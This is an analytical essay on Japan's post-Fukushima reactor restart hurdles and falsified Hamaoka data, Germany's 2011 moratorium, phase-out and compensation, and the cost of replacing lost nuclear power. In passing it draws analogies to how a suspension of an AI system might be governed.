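The 2013 rules also require each reactor to have a backup facility that could keep the containment vessel intact after an event such as a deliberate aircraft crash. From there, operators could lower the pressure in the reactor, pump in water and vent gas through a filter. Utilities had five years to build it after the NRA approved the main plant's detailed design.

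Many fell behind, and in April 2019 the NRA said it would not extend the deadlines. A reactor without a finished facility had to go into cold shutdown the day after its deadline and stay there until the facility was finished. Mihama 3 restarted in June 2021 and had to stop that October. Its owner completed the facility in July 2022, but a water leak delayed the restart until September. Ohi 3 stopped in August 2022 and did not generate power again until January 2023. Genkai 3 and 4 also missed months of operation.

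This was a change from 2013, when the NRA let Ohi 3 and 4 run until their next inspection without fully meeting the new standards. A reactor without the missing facilities was not necessarily dangerous to run in the meantime, and TEPCO argues that other equipment required since 2013 can already deal with a severe accident. But the regulator could easily check whether a company had met a fixed deadline, and the company could not easily dispute the result.

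In 2026 the NRA relaxed the deadline for anti-terrorism facilities. Operators still have five years, but the period now starts at the final check before the main plant enters service, rather than at the design approval, which usually comes much earlier. The change took effect on 11 September, and Ziegler (2026), in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*, reported that it averted a shutdown. It did not extend the deadlines for Tokai 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, which had already passed.

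### Which obstacles mattered most

*All Politics is Local* (Aldrich and Fraser, 2017) tries to identify who could block a restart in practice. It draws on nearly thirty interviews and compares five cases using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. For instance, a governor's opposition might stop a restart only when a court or the regulator is also against it. An ordinary statistical comparison estimates the effect of each factor separately, so it can easily miss such a pattern, and it needs many more cases.

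The study found that the positions of courts, the regulator and governors mattered more to restarts than a reactor's age or size, and more than the positions of town councils and prefectural assemblies. It casts doubt on the popular picture of a single heroic governor holding back the nuclear industry, and on the assumption that utilities simply accept a governor's refusal. In its account, a restart fails when the actions of several veto players (people or bodies that can each block a decision) combine with particular physical conditions at the plant.

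The study appeared in 2017, when very few reactors had restarted, so it could not test its conclusions on most of the cases now available. Its finding about age and size is also limited, because owners scrapped many of the oldest and smallest reactors before any governor or judge had to decide about them. Age and size probably had a large influence on which reactors reached the veto players, even if they made little difference afterwards.

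The general result still fits later events. Several people had to agree before a reactor could restart, and the prime minister could not overrule them all. If a government suspended an AI system after an accident, the length of the halt might likewise depend more on how many separate approvals the system needed to return than on how frightened people had been. If a single minister could lift the suspension, a change of government could end it in a day.

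### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, with seven reactors on the Sea of Japan coast in Niigata Prefecture, ran into most of these obstacles in turn. TEPCO applied to restart Units 6 and 7 in September 2013. The NRA approved their basic design in December 2017 and the detailed design of Unit 7 in October 2020. In 2021, after security failures at the plant came to light, the NRA barred TEPCO from operating it. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023 and approved the detailed design of Unit 6 in September 2024.

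TEPCO still needed local consent, which was harder for it to get because it had run Fukushima Daiichi. The mayor of Kashiwazaki had said in 2017 that he wanted a plan for decommissioning at least one of the five other reactors first. In October 2025 TEPCO said it was considering closing Units 1 and 2. The governor of Niigata gave his consent that December, and the prefectural assembly passed a bill that allowed the restart to proceed. On 23 December Asia Business Daily described the local process as essentially complete.

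TEPCO started Unit 6 in January 2026, after 13 years and 10 months without operation, but suspended the start-up within hours. The company later resumed it, and the reactor entered commercial service on 16 April. It was the first reactor TEPCO had restarted since the accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The design reviews took about eleven of the roughly twelve years between the application and the start-up, and the governor gave his consent about fifteen months after they ended.

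Unit 7 shows how an approved reactor can be delayed again. TEPCO missed the 13 October 2025 deadline for finishing the unit's anti-terrorism facility, so the reactor must stay in cold shutdown until the facility is complete. The company had aimed to finish it in August 2029. According to 日本時事新聞, it announced on 26 November 2026 that it would have to revise the schedule, partly because some of the concrete had set unevenly, and gave no new date. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) puts the delay at more than a year.

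Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa may have to shut down again because its anti-terrorism facility may not be finished in time. The old rule required the facility by September 2029, and the 2026 change moves the deadline to April 2031. In early 2025, TEPCO provisionally expected to finish it in September 2031, five months after the new deadline.

### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric applied to restart Unit 4 of its Hamaoka plant in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. Prime Minister Kan had earlier asked the company to close the plant because of its earthquake risk. The restart effort suffered a setback on 5 January 2026, when Chubu disclosed irregularities in how it had calculated the strongest shaking the plant must be able to withstand. In July, the NRA announced that the company had tried to conceal data after the investigation began.

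World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) summarises the findings that a committee of outside experts reported in September. Staff had apparently understated possible earthquake vibrations because they felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. The falsification began by around 2012. Whistleblowers raised it in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed their concerns. Chubu withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman resigned.

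The scandal makes the NRA's slowness easier to defend. If the agency had kept to the six-month timetable of 2013, it might well have approved Hamaoka on false numbers. The slow review cannot have been the original cause of the cheating, because Chubu's staff seem to have started before the new safety rules existed. Still, the committee did blame pressure over the schedule, and supporters of quicker restarts could argue that long delays tempt companies to cheat.

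*Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the resignations came at an awkward time for Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, whose government had been speeding up restarts as energy costs rose.

### Keeping an idle reactor fit to run

The owner of a shut-down reactor that may restart has to keep its fuel cooled, maintain pumps, valves and electrical systems that are rarely used, and employ trained operators. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 is officially still undergoing the periodic inspection that began on 23 August 2011. At Takahama, Kansai Electric moved the fuel into storage pools during the injunction and had to reload it before restarting.

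Several reactors had trouble after restarting. Takahama 4 ran for three days before a fault in its transformer and generator system shut it down, Mihama 3 had a water leak, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 paused within hours. A few incidents in 15 restarts do not prove that long idleness damages reactors, since reactors in regular use also break down. A lack of operating experience among staff is probably a more serious concern. Someone who joined Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2013 would have worked there for more than twelve years before seeing any of its reactors run.

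The legal requirements for running a reactor also changed while the reactors stood idle. A reactor in perfect mechanical condition in 2011 could not lawfully operate in 2014 without new defences, and an owner who built them might then face another order, like the one about Mount Daisen. Keeping a reactor fit to run therefore includes rebuilding parts of the plant to meet rules that may change again before the work is finished.

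### Public opinion

Most people in Japan opposed restarts for about a decade after the accident. In regular polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun from 2013 until 2022, about 30% of respondents were in favour and 50–60% against (World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*). Support then grew as the war in Ukraine raised energy prices. In March 2022, a poll by the country's main business newspaper found 53% in favour if safety could be ensured (Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022)).

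The table compares Asahi's poll results with those of the news agency Jiji Press. The newest Asahi figures come from RIA Novosti's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), and both Jiji polls come from Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025).

| Poll | For restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Asahi, 2013 to 2021 | about 30% | 50–60% |
| Asahi, 2022 | 38% | 47% |
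| Asahi, February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| Asahi, February 2026 | 51% | 35% |
| Jiji, July 2022 | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Jiji, December 2025 | 44.7% | 26.1% |

The two poll series are too different to compare usefully, but opposition has fallen in both since 2022. Support has not kept growing, and more people now say they have no view. All of these polls came before the committee's report on Hamaoka, which may have changed some minds.

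Public opinion explains little about when reactors restarted. Nine of the 15 were back by 2018, when opponents easily outnumbered supporters, and only five have restarted since an Asahi poll first found a majority in favour. The easier cases probably went first, at pressurised-water plants in prefectures that wanted them running. By the time most people supported restarts, most of the reactors still waiting had a geological fault underneath, a defective seawall or an owner that few people trusted.

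## How a three-month moratorium in Germany became a permanent phase-out

Unlike Japan, which has never passed a law to close its reactors, Germany passed one in 2002, loosened it a few months before Fukushima and tightened it again soon afterwards. Before tightening the law, Germany imposed a moratorium in March 2011 that covered only the oldest reactors. It was supposed to last three months, but none of those reactors ever ran again.

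### The exit of 2000 and the extension of 2010

In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a federal government with the Greens, a party that had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1980. The new government chose to bargain with the utilities that owned the reactors, and they reached a deal in June 2000. The law implementing the deal took effect in April 2002.

The law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still generate, rather than a closing date. The allowance was based on a 32-year working life, and once a reactor had used it up, it could no longer legally run. A reactor with 50 terawatt-hours left, for example, would last five years at 10 terawatt-hours a year, or ten years at half that rate. Owners could also move allowances from old reactors to newer ones.

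Kraemer (2012), in *Germany, Fukushima and global nuclear governance*, explains what each side gained from the deal. The owners could sell enough electricity to recover their investment and save for decommissioning, and regulators could not make them pay for safety retrofits. The state got an end to nuclear power, some time between 2021 and 2023, without having to expropriate anyone. Kraemer firmly opposes nuclear power, but the utilities did sign the deal. Two small reactors, Stade and Obrigheim, closed in 2003 and 2005, leaving the 17 that Germany had in 2011.

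In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats kept the system of allowances but enlarged them to give each reactor another eight or fourteen years. This would have pushed the last closures into the 2030s.

Kraemer calls the extension perhaps the most surprising event in German energy policy in 40 years, because policy had previously changed little between governments. Josef Göppel, a Bavarian member of the governing coalition, voted against the extension and warned that the ruling parties would lose elections over it. Kraemer also claims that opposition to nuclear power rarely fell below 70% in polls, though such figures depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

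### The moratorium and its legal basis

On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake, Merkel announced that she would suspend the extension for three months. The announcement had no legal force, because a German government cannot suspend an act of parliament. The next day, after meeting the premiers of the states with nuclear plants, she announced a three-month shutdown of the reactors that had started up by the end of 1980, while experts reviewed the safety of the whole fleet.

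Seven reactors were that old: Biblis A and B, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1, Isar 1, Unterweser and Brunsbüttel. People usually count eight because Krümmel, a newer reactor that technical faults had already shut down, also stayed off. Brunsbüttel was already off too, so the moratorium took at most six working reactors off the grid, and the other nine could keep running.

In Germany the states supervise nuclear plants on behalf of the federal government. On 16 March the federal environment ministry asked them to issue the shutdown orders under section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. This provision allows a regulator to stop a reactor temporarily if it breaches the law or its licence, or if its condition could endanger people or property through radiation. Nobody had found such a breach or danger at the seven reactors that week. The ministry argued that the events in Japan gave grounds to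 suspect a danger, and that suspicion was enough for a temporary order.

Merkel was in a slightly stronger position than Naoto Kan, who had no power to close the Hamaoka plant and could only ask its operator to do so. She had a legal power, but it was meant for faults at a particular plant, and she used it on a whole age group of reactors.

The state of Hesse ordered the utility RWE to stop its two reactors at Biblis on 18 March, and RWE sued on 1 April. Hesse had not declared its order immediately enforceable, so the lawsuit suspended it. RWE could lawfully have restarted Biblis A while the case was pending, but chose not to. The other owners complied without going to court. Like Chubu Electric in Japan, they presumably saw little to gain from a public fight over an old reactor while Fukushima was on the news every evening.

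### The election in Baden-Württemberg

Voters in Baden-Württemberg, a rich industrial state in the south-west with two of the seven reactors, elected a new parliament on 27 March. The Christian Democrats had led the state since 1953, and their government strongly supported nuclear power. That government lost its majority to the Greens and Social Democrats, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state.

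Critics suspected from the start that the moratorium was an election manoeuvre. Three days before the vote, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quoted the minutes of a meeting at which the federal economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, had apparently told industry leaders that the coming state elections had prompted it. Brüderle said the minutes misreported him.

The governing coalition's fear of losing the election may have prompted the moratorium, which began twelve days before the vote. Its defeat then made the moratorium much harder to lift. Kersten (2012) writes in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, a legal analysis of the German response, that "the federal government got the message." To lift the moratorium in June, the coalition would have had to switch seven old reactors back on soon after losing one of its safest states, partly over nuclear power.

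### The two commissions

The government asked two bodies for advice. One was the Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical experts, which examined how well every German plant would withstand earthquakes, floods, aircraft crashes, terrorism and other threats. It reported in mid-May that the plants displayed "a high degree of robustness" and did not call for any of them to close. But it found that four of the seven oldest reactors (Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1) had no proven protection against the crash of even a small aircraft.

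Merkel had also set up an Ethics Commission on 22 March. Its chairmen were Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister from her party, and Matthias Kleiner, the head of Germany's main research funding body. The members included clergymen, professors and the head of the chemicals company BASF, but nobody from the companies that ran the reactors. On 30 May the commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade.

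The Ethics Commission did not claim that German reactors had become more dangerous. It accepted that the risks were the same as before Fukushima and argued that people now had good reason to judge them differently. Kersten sets out the three reasons it gave:

- The accident had happened in a technically advanced country, so Germans could no longer assume that nothing similar would happen to them.
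- Weeks later nobody could foresee the end of the disaster, add up the damage or draw a boundary around the affected area.
- The plant had met an event that it was not designed to withstand, which showed how much a technical risk assessment depends on its assumptions.

A 15-metre wave cannot reach a reactor in Bavaria, but the third reason partly answers this objection, since the commission cared less about tsunamis than about whether engineers could list in advance everything that might go wrong. The same concern applies to large dams and chemical works, which Germany kept, so it was not enough to justify closing nuclear plants. Some members of the commission rejected nuclear power outright because they thought a nuclear catastrophe would be too large to weigh against any benefits. Others were willing to weigh the two, and concluded that Germany could get its electricity from less risky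 sources. Both groups could sign a recommendation to phase out nuclear power, but the second group's conclusion depends entirely on how good the replacements are.

Kersten thinks the government used the two bodies strategically, with the Ethics Commission justifying the exit from nuclear power and the Reactor Safety Commission justifying the delay. He finds it odd that the policy treats reactors as too dangerous to keep but safe enough to run for another eleven years. He still considers it lawful, because parliament may reassess a known risk after a catastrophe and weigh it against electricity prices, security of supply and climate change.

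### The law of summer 2011

The cabinet agreed on the bill on 6 June, and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 30 June. Of the 600 members who voted, 513 were in favour and 79 against. *Fukushima and the Lessons of History* (Uekoetter, 2012) reports that most of the votes against came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit. Hardly any of the opposition therefore came from members who wanted to keep the reactors. Sixty-one Greens voted for the bill and six abstained.

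The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act took effect on 6 August. It cancelled the extra allowances granted in 2010 and set a closing deadline for every reactor, even those that had not used up their 2002 allowances.

| Last permitted date of operation | Reactors |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2011 | Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Krümmel, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1, Unterweser |
| End of 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld |
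| End of 2017 | Gundremmingen B |
| End of 2019 | Philippsburg 2 |
| End of 2021 | Brokdorf, Grohnde, Gundremmingen C |
| End of 2022 | Emsland, Isar 2, Neckarwestheim 2 |

The government could keep one of the eight closed reactors on standby until March 2013 in case electricity ran short. The Federal Network Agency, which oversees the grid, decided this was unnecessary. The law offered the owners no compensation, on the grounds that their reactors had already paid for themselves.

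### Why the moratorium was never lifted

The shutdown orders lapsed in mid-June, and the law that permanently closed the reactors took effect in August. For about seven weeks in between, no order or law stopped the owners from restarting the reactors, but they left them off. The Bundestag was about to close them, so there was little point in paying for a restart.

The government could write the new law within weeks because most of it already existed. Under the 2002 law, which Germany followed until it extended the reactors' lifetimes in 2010, the last reactor would have closed between 2021 and 2023. The 2011 law set the date at the end of 2022, so the final date hardly moved. The new law did set fixed deadlines and close eight reactors early, but some of those were already near their end. Biblis A and Neckarwestheim 1 had almost used up their allowances when the 2010 extension kept them open.

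The owners had also spent ten years preparing for an exit. Uekoetter argues that German utilities had never fully committed to nuclear power, and that by the 1980s they knew they had planned far more reactors than the country needed. He says abandoning it had become "the path of least resistance", and Fukushima sped up a decades-old decline. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* likewise describes the exit as the result of fifty years of public argument. The foundation is close to the Greens and has an interest in playing down the role of panic.

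The older plan does not fully explain the phase-out. Even Uekoetter thinks that Merkel would not have changed her mind without the accident, which she called "a watershed for the world, and a watershed for me personally". Without it, the 2010 extension would have stayed in force at least until another coalition had the votes to repeal it. The accident forced the government to act when it did, and the government then turned to the older plan.

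The decision probably lasted because it had broad support. The exit of 2000 was the policy of the Social Democrats and Greens, and their opponents, the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, weakened it after taking power. In 2011 those two parties wrote the phase-out law themselves. After that, no party with a realistic chance of leading the government wanted the reactors back, and the policy survived a change of chancellor. The reactors' owners could still go to court, but by then their disputes were mostly about money.

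If legislators suspended an AI system for three months after an accident, they would have no such plan unless someone had written one beforehand. Without one, they would have only those three months to agree on the terms of a permanent shutdown, and would more likely let the suspension lapse.

### What the state owed the owners

RWE won its case against the moratorium, but two years too late to affect the reactors. On 27 February 2013 the Hessian Administrative Court in Kassel ruled that the orders for Biblis had been unlawful, because Hesse had not heard the company before issuing them and the orders did not meet the conditions of section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. In December the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal.

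RWE then claimed 235 million euros in damages. E.ON claimed about 380 million and EnBW 261 million for their own reactors, but regional courts dismissed both claims in 2016. The court in Hanover held that E.ON should have challenged the orders in 2011, which would have let it restart its reactors. The companies later gave up their claims over the moratorium as part of wider settlements with the government, so the state's illegal action cost it fairly little.

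The Thirteenth Amendment mattered much more, because it permanently ended the owners' right to run their reactors. E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. On 6 December 2016, the court upheld the phase-out itself. It held that parliament could react to a change in public attitudes after Fukushima, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German plants. It also held that the closing dates were not an expropriation, because the state had not taken the reactors for its own use.

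The court nevertheless found that parliament should have provided compensation for two kinds of loss:

- **Unused allowances from 2002.** RWE and Vattenfall held rights to generate electricity that they could not use up in their own reactors before the new closing dates. RWE had received a large allowance in exchange for giving up a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, and Vattenfall's reactors had used up very little because they had stood idle since 2007, apart from a brief run at Krümmel in 2009. E.ON had enough other reactors to use its allowances.
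- **Wasted investments.** Between late October 2010, when the Bundestag passed the extension, and mid-March 2011, owners had spent money on their plants in the belief that they would run for longer.

Owners could not claim the profits they would have made from the extra years granted in 2010. This kept the bill much lower, because the 2010 allowances were far larger than what the companies had left from 2002. The distinction seems fair, because the owners had given something up in exchange for the 2002 allowances, while the 2010 ones were a political gift that lasted three months.

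Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the Constitutional Court ruled in September 2020 that the law had never properly entered into force. The court also found it unreasonable that the law would have required Vattenfall to try to sell its allowances to a competitor before knowing what terms it had to accept.

Vattenfall had also brought a case against Germany in May 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes in Washington, under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. It demanded about 4.7 billion euros plus interest. German companies could not use this route against their own government, so critics complained that foreign owners had better protection than domestic ones. The case ended after nearly nine years without a ruling on whether Germany owed anything.

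On 5 March 2021 the government and the four companies announced a settlement, which parliament put into law that summer. The companies dropped all pending cases, including the arbitration.

| Company | Payment in millions of euros | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Unused allowances |
| RWE | 880 | Unused allowances and some wasted investments |
| EnBW | 80 | Wasted investments |
| E.ON | 42.5 | Wasted investments |
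| Total | 2,427.5 | |

Vattenfall received about 30% of what it had demanded from the tribunal, before interest. The government had to pay back considerably more because of a tax on nuclear fuel, which it had introduced alongside the 2010 extension and kept collecting after cancelling the extension. In 2017 the Constitutional Court declared the tax void because the federal government had no power to create a new tax of that kind, and the companies got about 6.3 billion euros back. In the figures that circulate, this tax refund is easy to confuse with compensation for the phase-out. The cost of the phase-out to German society is a much larger question and does not depend on either payment.

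### The extension of 2022

By 2022 only three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, were still running, and the 2011 law required them to close by 31 December. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries to Germany. This was a severe test of the law, because Germany was about to close three working power stations while it was short of fuel.

The economy and environment ministries, both under Green ministers, considered extending the plants' operation in March 2022 and advised against it. Some of their reasons resulted from the phase-out law itself. The owners had ordered no fuel beyond 2022, and the ministries did not expect new fuel rods before autumn 2023. The plants had also skipped the thorough safety review due in 2019, because the law exempted reactors that were about to close. Supporters of nuclear power suspected that the ministries had decided on their answer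 in advance, but the closing date had been set ten years ahead, and preparations for running the plants beyond it had stopped in the meantime.

The governing parties argued all summer. The Greens were willing to keep two reactors in southern Germany as a reserve, while the Free Democrats wanted all three to run until 2024. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, ended the dispute by using his authority to set government policy and deciding that all three could run until 15 April 2023 on the fuel they already had. Parliament changed the law in November, and the reactors closed on that date.

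Germany's last three reactors supplied only about 5% of its electricity by then, according to Zimová (2026), *German chancellor*. She also cites a YouGov poll from that spring in which about two-thirds of respondents opposed the closure and 26% approved of it. The same energy crisis had moved opinion in Japan, but Japan's government could hope to restart idled reactors, while Germany's could only delay closing the three it had left.

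### Merz's verdict, and what dismantling has ruled out

Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat like Merkel, became chancellor in 2025. In mid-January 2026 he told a business audience in Saxony-Anhalt that it "was a serious strategic mistake to phase out nuclear energy". He said Germany lacked generating capacity and that, three years earlier, it should at least have kept its last plants running, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany’s shut down of nuclear plants a ‘huge mistake’, says Merz* (2026). His economy minister, Katherina Reiche, also called the exit a "huge mistake", according to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*.

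Neither of them proposed to undo it. On 10 March 2026, after meeting the Czech prime minister in Berlin, Merz said, "The decision is irreversible." Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports that he also said he regretted this, but that the government would now concentrate on the energy policy it had.

The phase-out is irreversible partly for political reasons. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reports that Merz would need a majority in the Bundestag to change the law. His Social Democratic coalition partners oppose this, so he would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, which he has ruled out working with. On the day Merz spoke, the Social Democratic environment minister, Carsten Schneider, said in a ministry statement that the agreement of 15 years earlier had been good for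 the country. Merz's ally Markus Söder, the premier of Bavaria, still wants to return to nuclear power in some form.

The owners of the last three reactors have removed all the fuel and dismantled parts of the plants, and they no longer hold operating licences. To restart the reactors, they would have to rebuild large sections of each plant and then get it approved again under current safety standards. Demolition crews have also blown up the cooling towers at three other plants, Philippsburg, Grafenrheinfeld and Gundremmingen.

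A group of former plant managers disputes that this makes a return impossible. They wrote to Merz in June 2026 that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They relied on a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could be modernised and that investors would find this attractive without subsidies.

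The figure of 14 is doubtful. Only nine of Germany's reactors were still running after the summer of 2011, so at least five on the list have not run for 15 years or more. The managers admit that the present owners have no interest in a restart under current conditions, and they ask for a change in the law and a stop to dismantling. But engineers can replace a cooling tower or a pump, so "irreversible" is too strong if it means that no amount of money could bring a reactor back.

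Germany can no longer restart its reactors quickly and cheaply. In early 2023 the owner of Isar 2 had a working plant, a trained staff and a licence, and mainly needed fuel, a safety review and a change in the law. Restarting the same reactor in 2026 would be a construction project. TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after almost 14 years because it had maintained the plant throughout, at great expense and with no certainty that it would ever run again. German owners had no reason to do the same once the law had fixed a closing date.

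## How Japan replaced the electricity and what it cost

Japan's utilities lost all their reactors in fourteen months, while Germany's had more than eleven years to replace the last of theirs. The Japanese utilities filled the gap mostly by burning more gas, coal and oil in existing power stations, and their customers used less electricity. The halt itself caused no blackouts, but it cost about 3 trillion yen a year, and higher electricity prices probably caused some deaths in cold weather.

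### Finding replacement power in 2011

The earthquake affected 14.5 gigawatts of fuel-burning plants belonging to TEPCO and its northern neighbour, Tohoku Electric, as well as 12.4 gigawatts of nuclear plants, according to Haarscher and colleagues. TEPCO began rolling blackouts in mid-March, cutting off customers for up to three hours at a time. It could switch off only large blocks of the grid, so critical facilities inside a block lost power too. Western Japan had electricity to spare but could send only about a gigawatt east, because its grid runs at 60 hertz and the eastern grid at 50. The frequencies differ because nineteenth-century entrepreneurs bought American generators for the west and German ones for the east.

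By mid-July TEPCO had rebuilt its capacity to 55.6 gigawatts, compared with a peak demand of 60 gigawatts the summer before. It repaired three damaged stations, reopened one that had been out of use for a year, and installed gas turbines and diesel generators at its existing sites. Running the surviving gas and oil plants for many more hours a day helped even more. Haarscher and colleagues point out that TEPCO had these plants because, as a regional monopoly with weak links to its neighbours, it had to keep its own reserve. A company that replaces staff with AI has no comparable reason to keep the old staff on standby.

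To help replace the lost electricity, the government exempted the emergency generators from environmental assessment and let the fuel-burning plants that replaced the reactors postpone their periodic inspections for up to a year. In those same months, reactors still had to shut down for their equivalent inspections.

Japan was also lucky with gas. Qatar had expanded its production of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships can carry, hoping to sell it to the United States, but the Americans then began producing shale gas. Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, part of METI, explains in its *FY 2014 Annual Report on Energy (Energy White Paper 2015) Outline* (2015) that this left Qatar looking for customers in Europe and Asia. Qatar's sales to Japan more than doubled, from 10.8 billion cubic metres in 2010 to 22.6 billion in 2013. Japanese and Korean gas companies also diverted cargoes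 to TEPCO. The extra gas would have been much harder to get in a year when gas was scarce, such as 2022.

### The forecast for summer 2012

In *Immediate Supply-Demand Stabilization Measures* (Cabinet Secretariat, 29 July 2011), a Japanese government council forecast that if no reactor returned from inspection, electricity supply the following summer would fall short of peak demand by 10.4% in eastern Japan and 8.3% in the centre and west. The combined shortfall would be about 16.6 gigawatts, or 9% of national peak demand. A grid normally needs a surplus of at least 3%, and preferably 8%.

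The estimates that Haarscher and colleagues reproduce varied widely by utility. Kansai Electric was 17% short and Kyushu Electric almost 12%, while Chugoku Electric, whose service area lies between theirs, had 14% to spare.

The shortage did not happen. Ohi 3 and 4 restarted in July 2012 and helped Kansai through that summer. The summer of 2014 was a fuller test of managing without reactors, because none ran in Japan, and the utilities still met demand.

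The council had cautiously assumed that demand would match the 2010 peak or the utility's projection, whichever was higher. In effect, it assumed that customers would go back to their old habits. Yet the same document reported that demand in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions was already more than 10% lower. The assumption was reasonable for working out how much electricity Japan needed to save, but poor for predicting blackouts. Prime Minister Noda's warning in June 2012 that Kansai would be 15% short had a similar weakness.

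### Power saving

From July to September 2011, the government ordered large customers in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to cut their electricity use on working days by 15% from the previous summer. It could legally order this only for customers with contracts of 500 kilowatts or more, so it asked small businesses and households to make the same cut voluntarily.

Demand in the two regions fell by more than 15%. In the Tokyo area, large customers cut their use by 27–29%, small businesses by 19% and households by 6–11%. Cooler weather than in summer 2010 accounted for about a quarter of the reduction in August and less in June and July.

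Most of the saving lasted for almost four years, although the mandatory limits applied only in 2011. Higher prices cannot explain the early saving, since many utilities did not raise their rates until 2013. People knew there was a shortage and wanted to help, and the government told them how. As the sense of crisis faded, households went back to using their air conditioners more. But by then many people had replaced old equipment with more efficient models, which kept demand down.

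Saving electricity was much harder for large factories than for offices and shops. Offices and shops mainly cut lighting and air conditioning, and found this fairly easy, so they had probably been using more than they needed. In the Tokyo area, about a quarter of the large factories' reduction came from generating their own electricity, and another 30% from changing their hours of operation. Haarscher and colleagues report costs of about 4 billion yen in electronics manufacturing and almost 8.6 billion in iron and steel. Many factories gave up these measures after 2011. Presumably, some heavy users of AI could likewise cut back at once, while others would need an expensive substitute.

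### Where 100 units of electricity went

Japan replaced some of its lost nuclear output with fuel and did without the rest. In fiscal 2010, which ran from April 2010 to March 2011 and fell almost entirely before the accident, the power companies generated 987 billion kilowatt-hours. In fiscal 2014, the first full year without any nuclear power, they generated 879 billion, or 11% less. These figures come from the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's statistical release for fiscal 2014, *平成26年度(2014年度)エネルギー需給実績を取りまとめました(確報)* (2016).

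The agency reports how much energy from each source went into generating electricity, so the table divides each year's output in proportion to those inputs. The shares are approximate because plants differ in efficiency.

| Source | Fiscal 2010 | Fiscal 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 29 | 0 | −29 |
| Gas | 28 | 39 | +11 |
| Coal | 27 | 31 | +4 |
| Oil | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Hydropower and other renewables | 9 | 10 | +1 |
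| Total | 100 | 89 | −11 |

Fuel replaced 17 of the 29 units of electricity that Japan lost, or roughly three-fifths. Renewables replaced one, and total output fell by the other 11, or roughly two-fifths.

The 11 units overstate how much electricity use fell. Total consumption, which includes electricity factories generate for themselves, fell by only 7.5%, or about 8 units on the same scale. Most of the other 3 units probably came from factories and independent producers running their own generators, many of which also burn fuel. On this measure, lower use made up for a little over a quarter of the loss.

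The size of the fall in electricity output also depends heavily on the starting year. In fiscal 2010, manufacturing grew by almost 9% as Japan recovered from the financial crisis, and electricity output jumped by 6.5%. Measured from fiscal 2009 instead, electricity output fell by only about 5%, enough to cover roughly a sixth of the lost nuclear power. But the fall since 2010 is hard to attribute to a shrinking economy, since manufacturing output in fiscal 2014 was only about 1% lower than four years earlier.

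Much of the emergency supply came from oil, the most expensive of the three fuels. Power companies' oil use rose to two and a half times its 2010 level by fiscal 2012, then fell by almost half over the next two years. Japan's carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by 8% between fiscal 2010 and 2013, even though total energy use fell.

### The fuel bill and electricity prices

The July 2011 forecast also estimated the cost. METI assumed that gas and oil plants would have to replace 274.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Their fuel cost about 12.5 yen per kilowatt-hour and a reactor's about 1 yen, so each replaced kilowatt-hour cost an extra 11.5 yen. That comes to almost 3.2 trillion yen a year, or about a fifth of what the country spent on electricity.

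The ministry's later estimate was very close to this, at an average of 3.1 trillion yen a year for 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of GDP (cited in Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*). Eurasia Review's *Japan Energy Profile* gives about the same amount, $30 billion a year.

The ministry may again have assumed that fuel replaced all of the lost output. If so, 3.1 trillion yen is a fair estimate of the extra fuel cost only if people would have saved as much electricity with the reactors running, because the reactors' full output would then have reduced fuel use. If people saved electricity because of the halt, the extra fuel probably cost closer to 2 trillion yen. In that case the halt also led to dark corridors, warm offices and night shifts, which nobody has properly priced.

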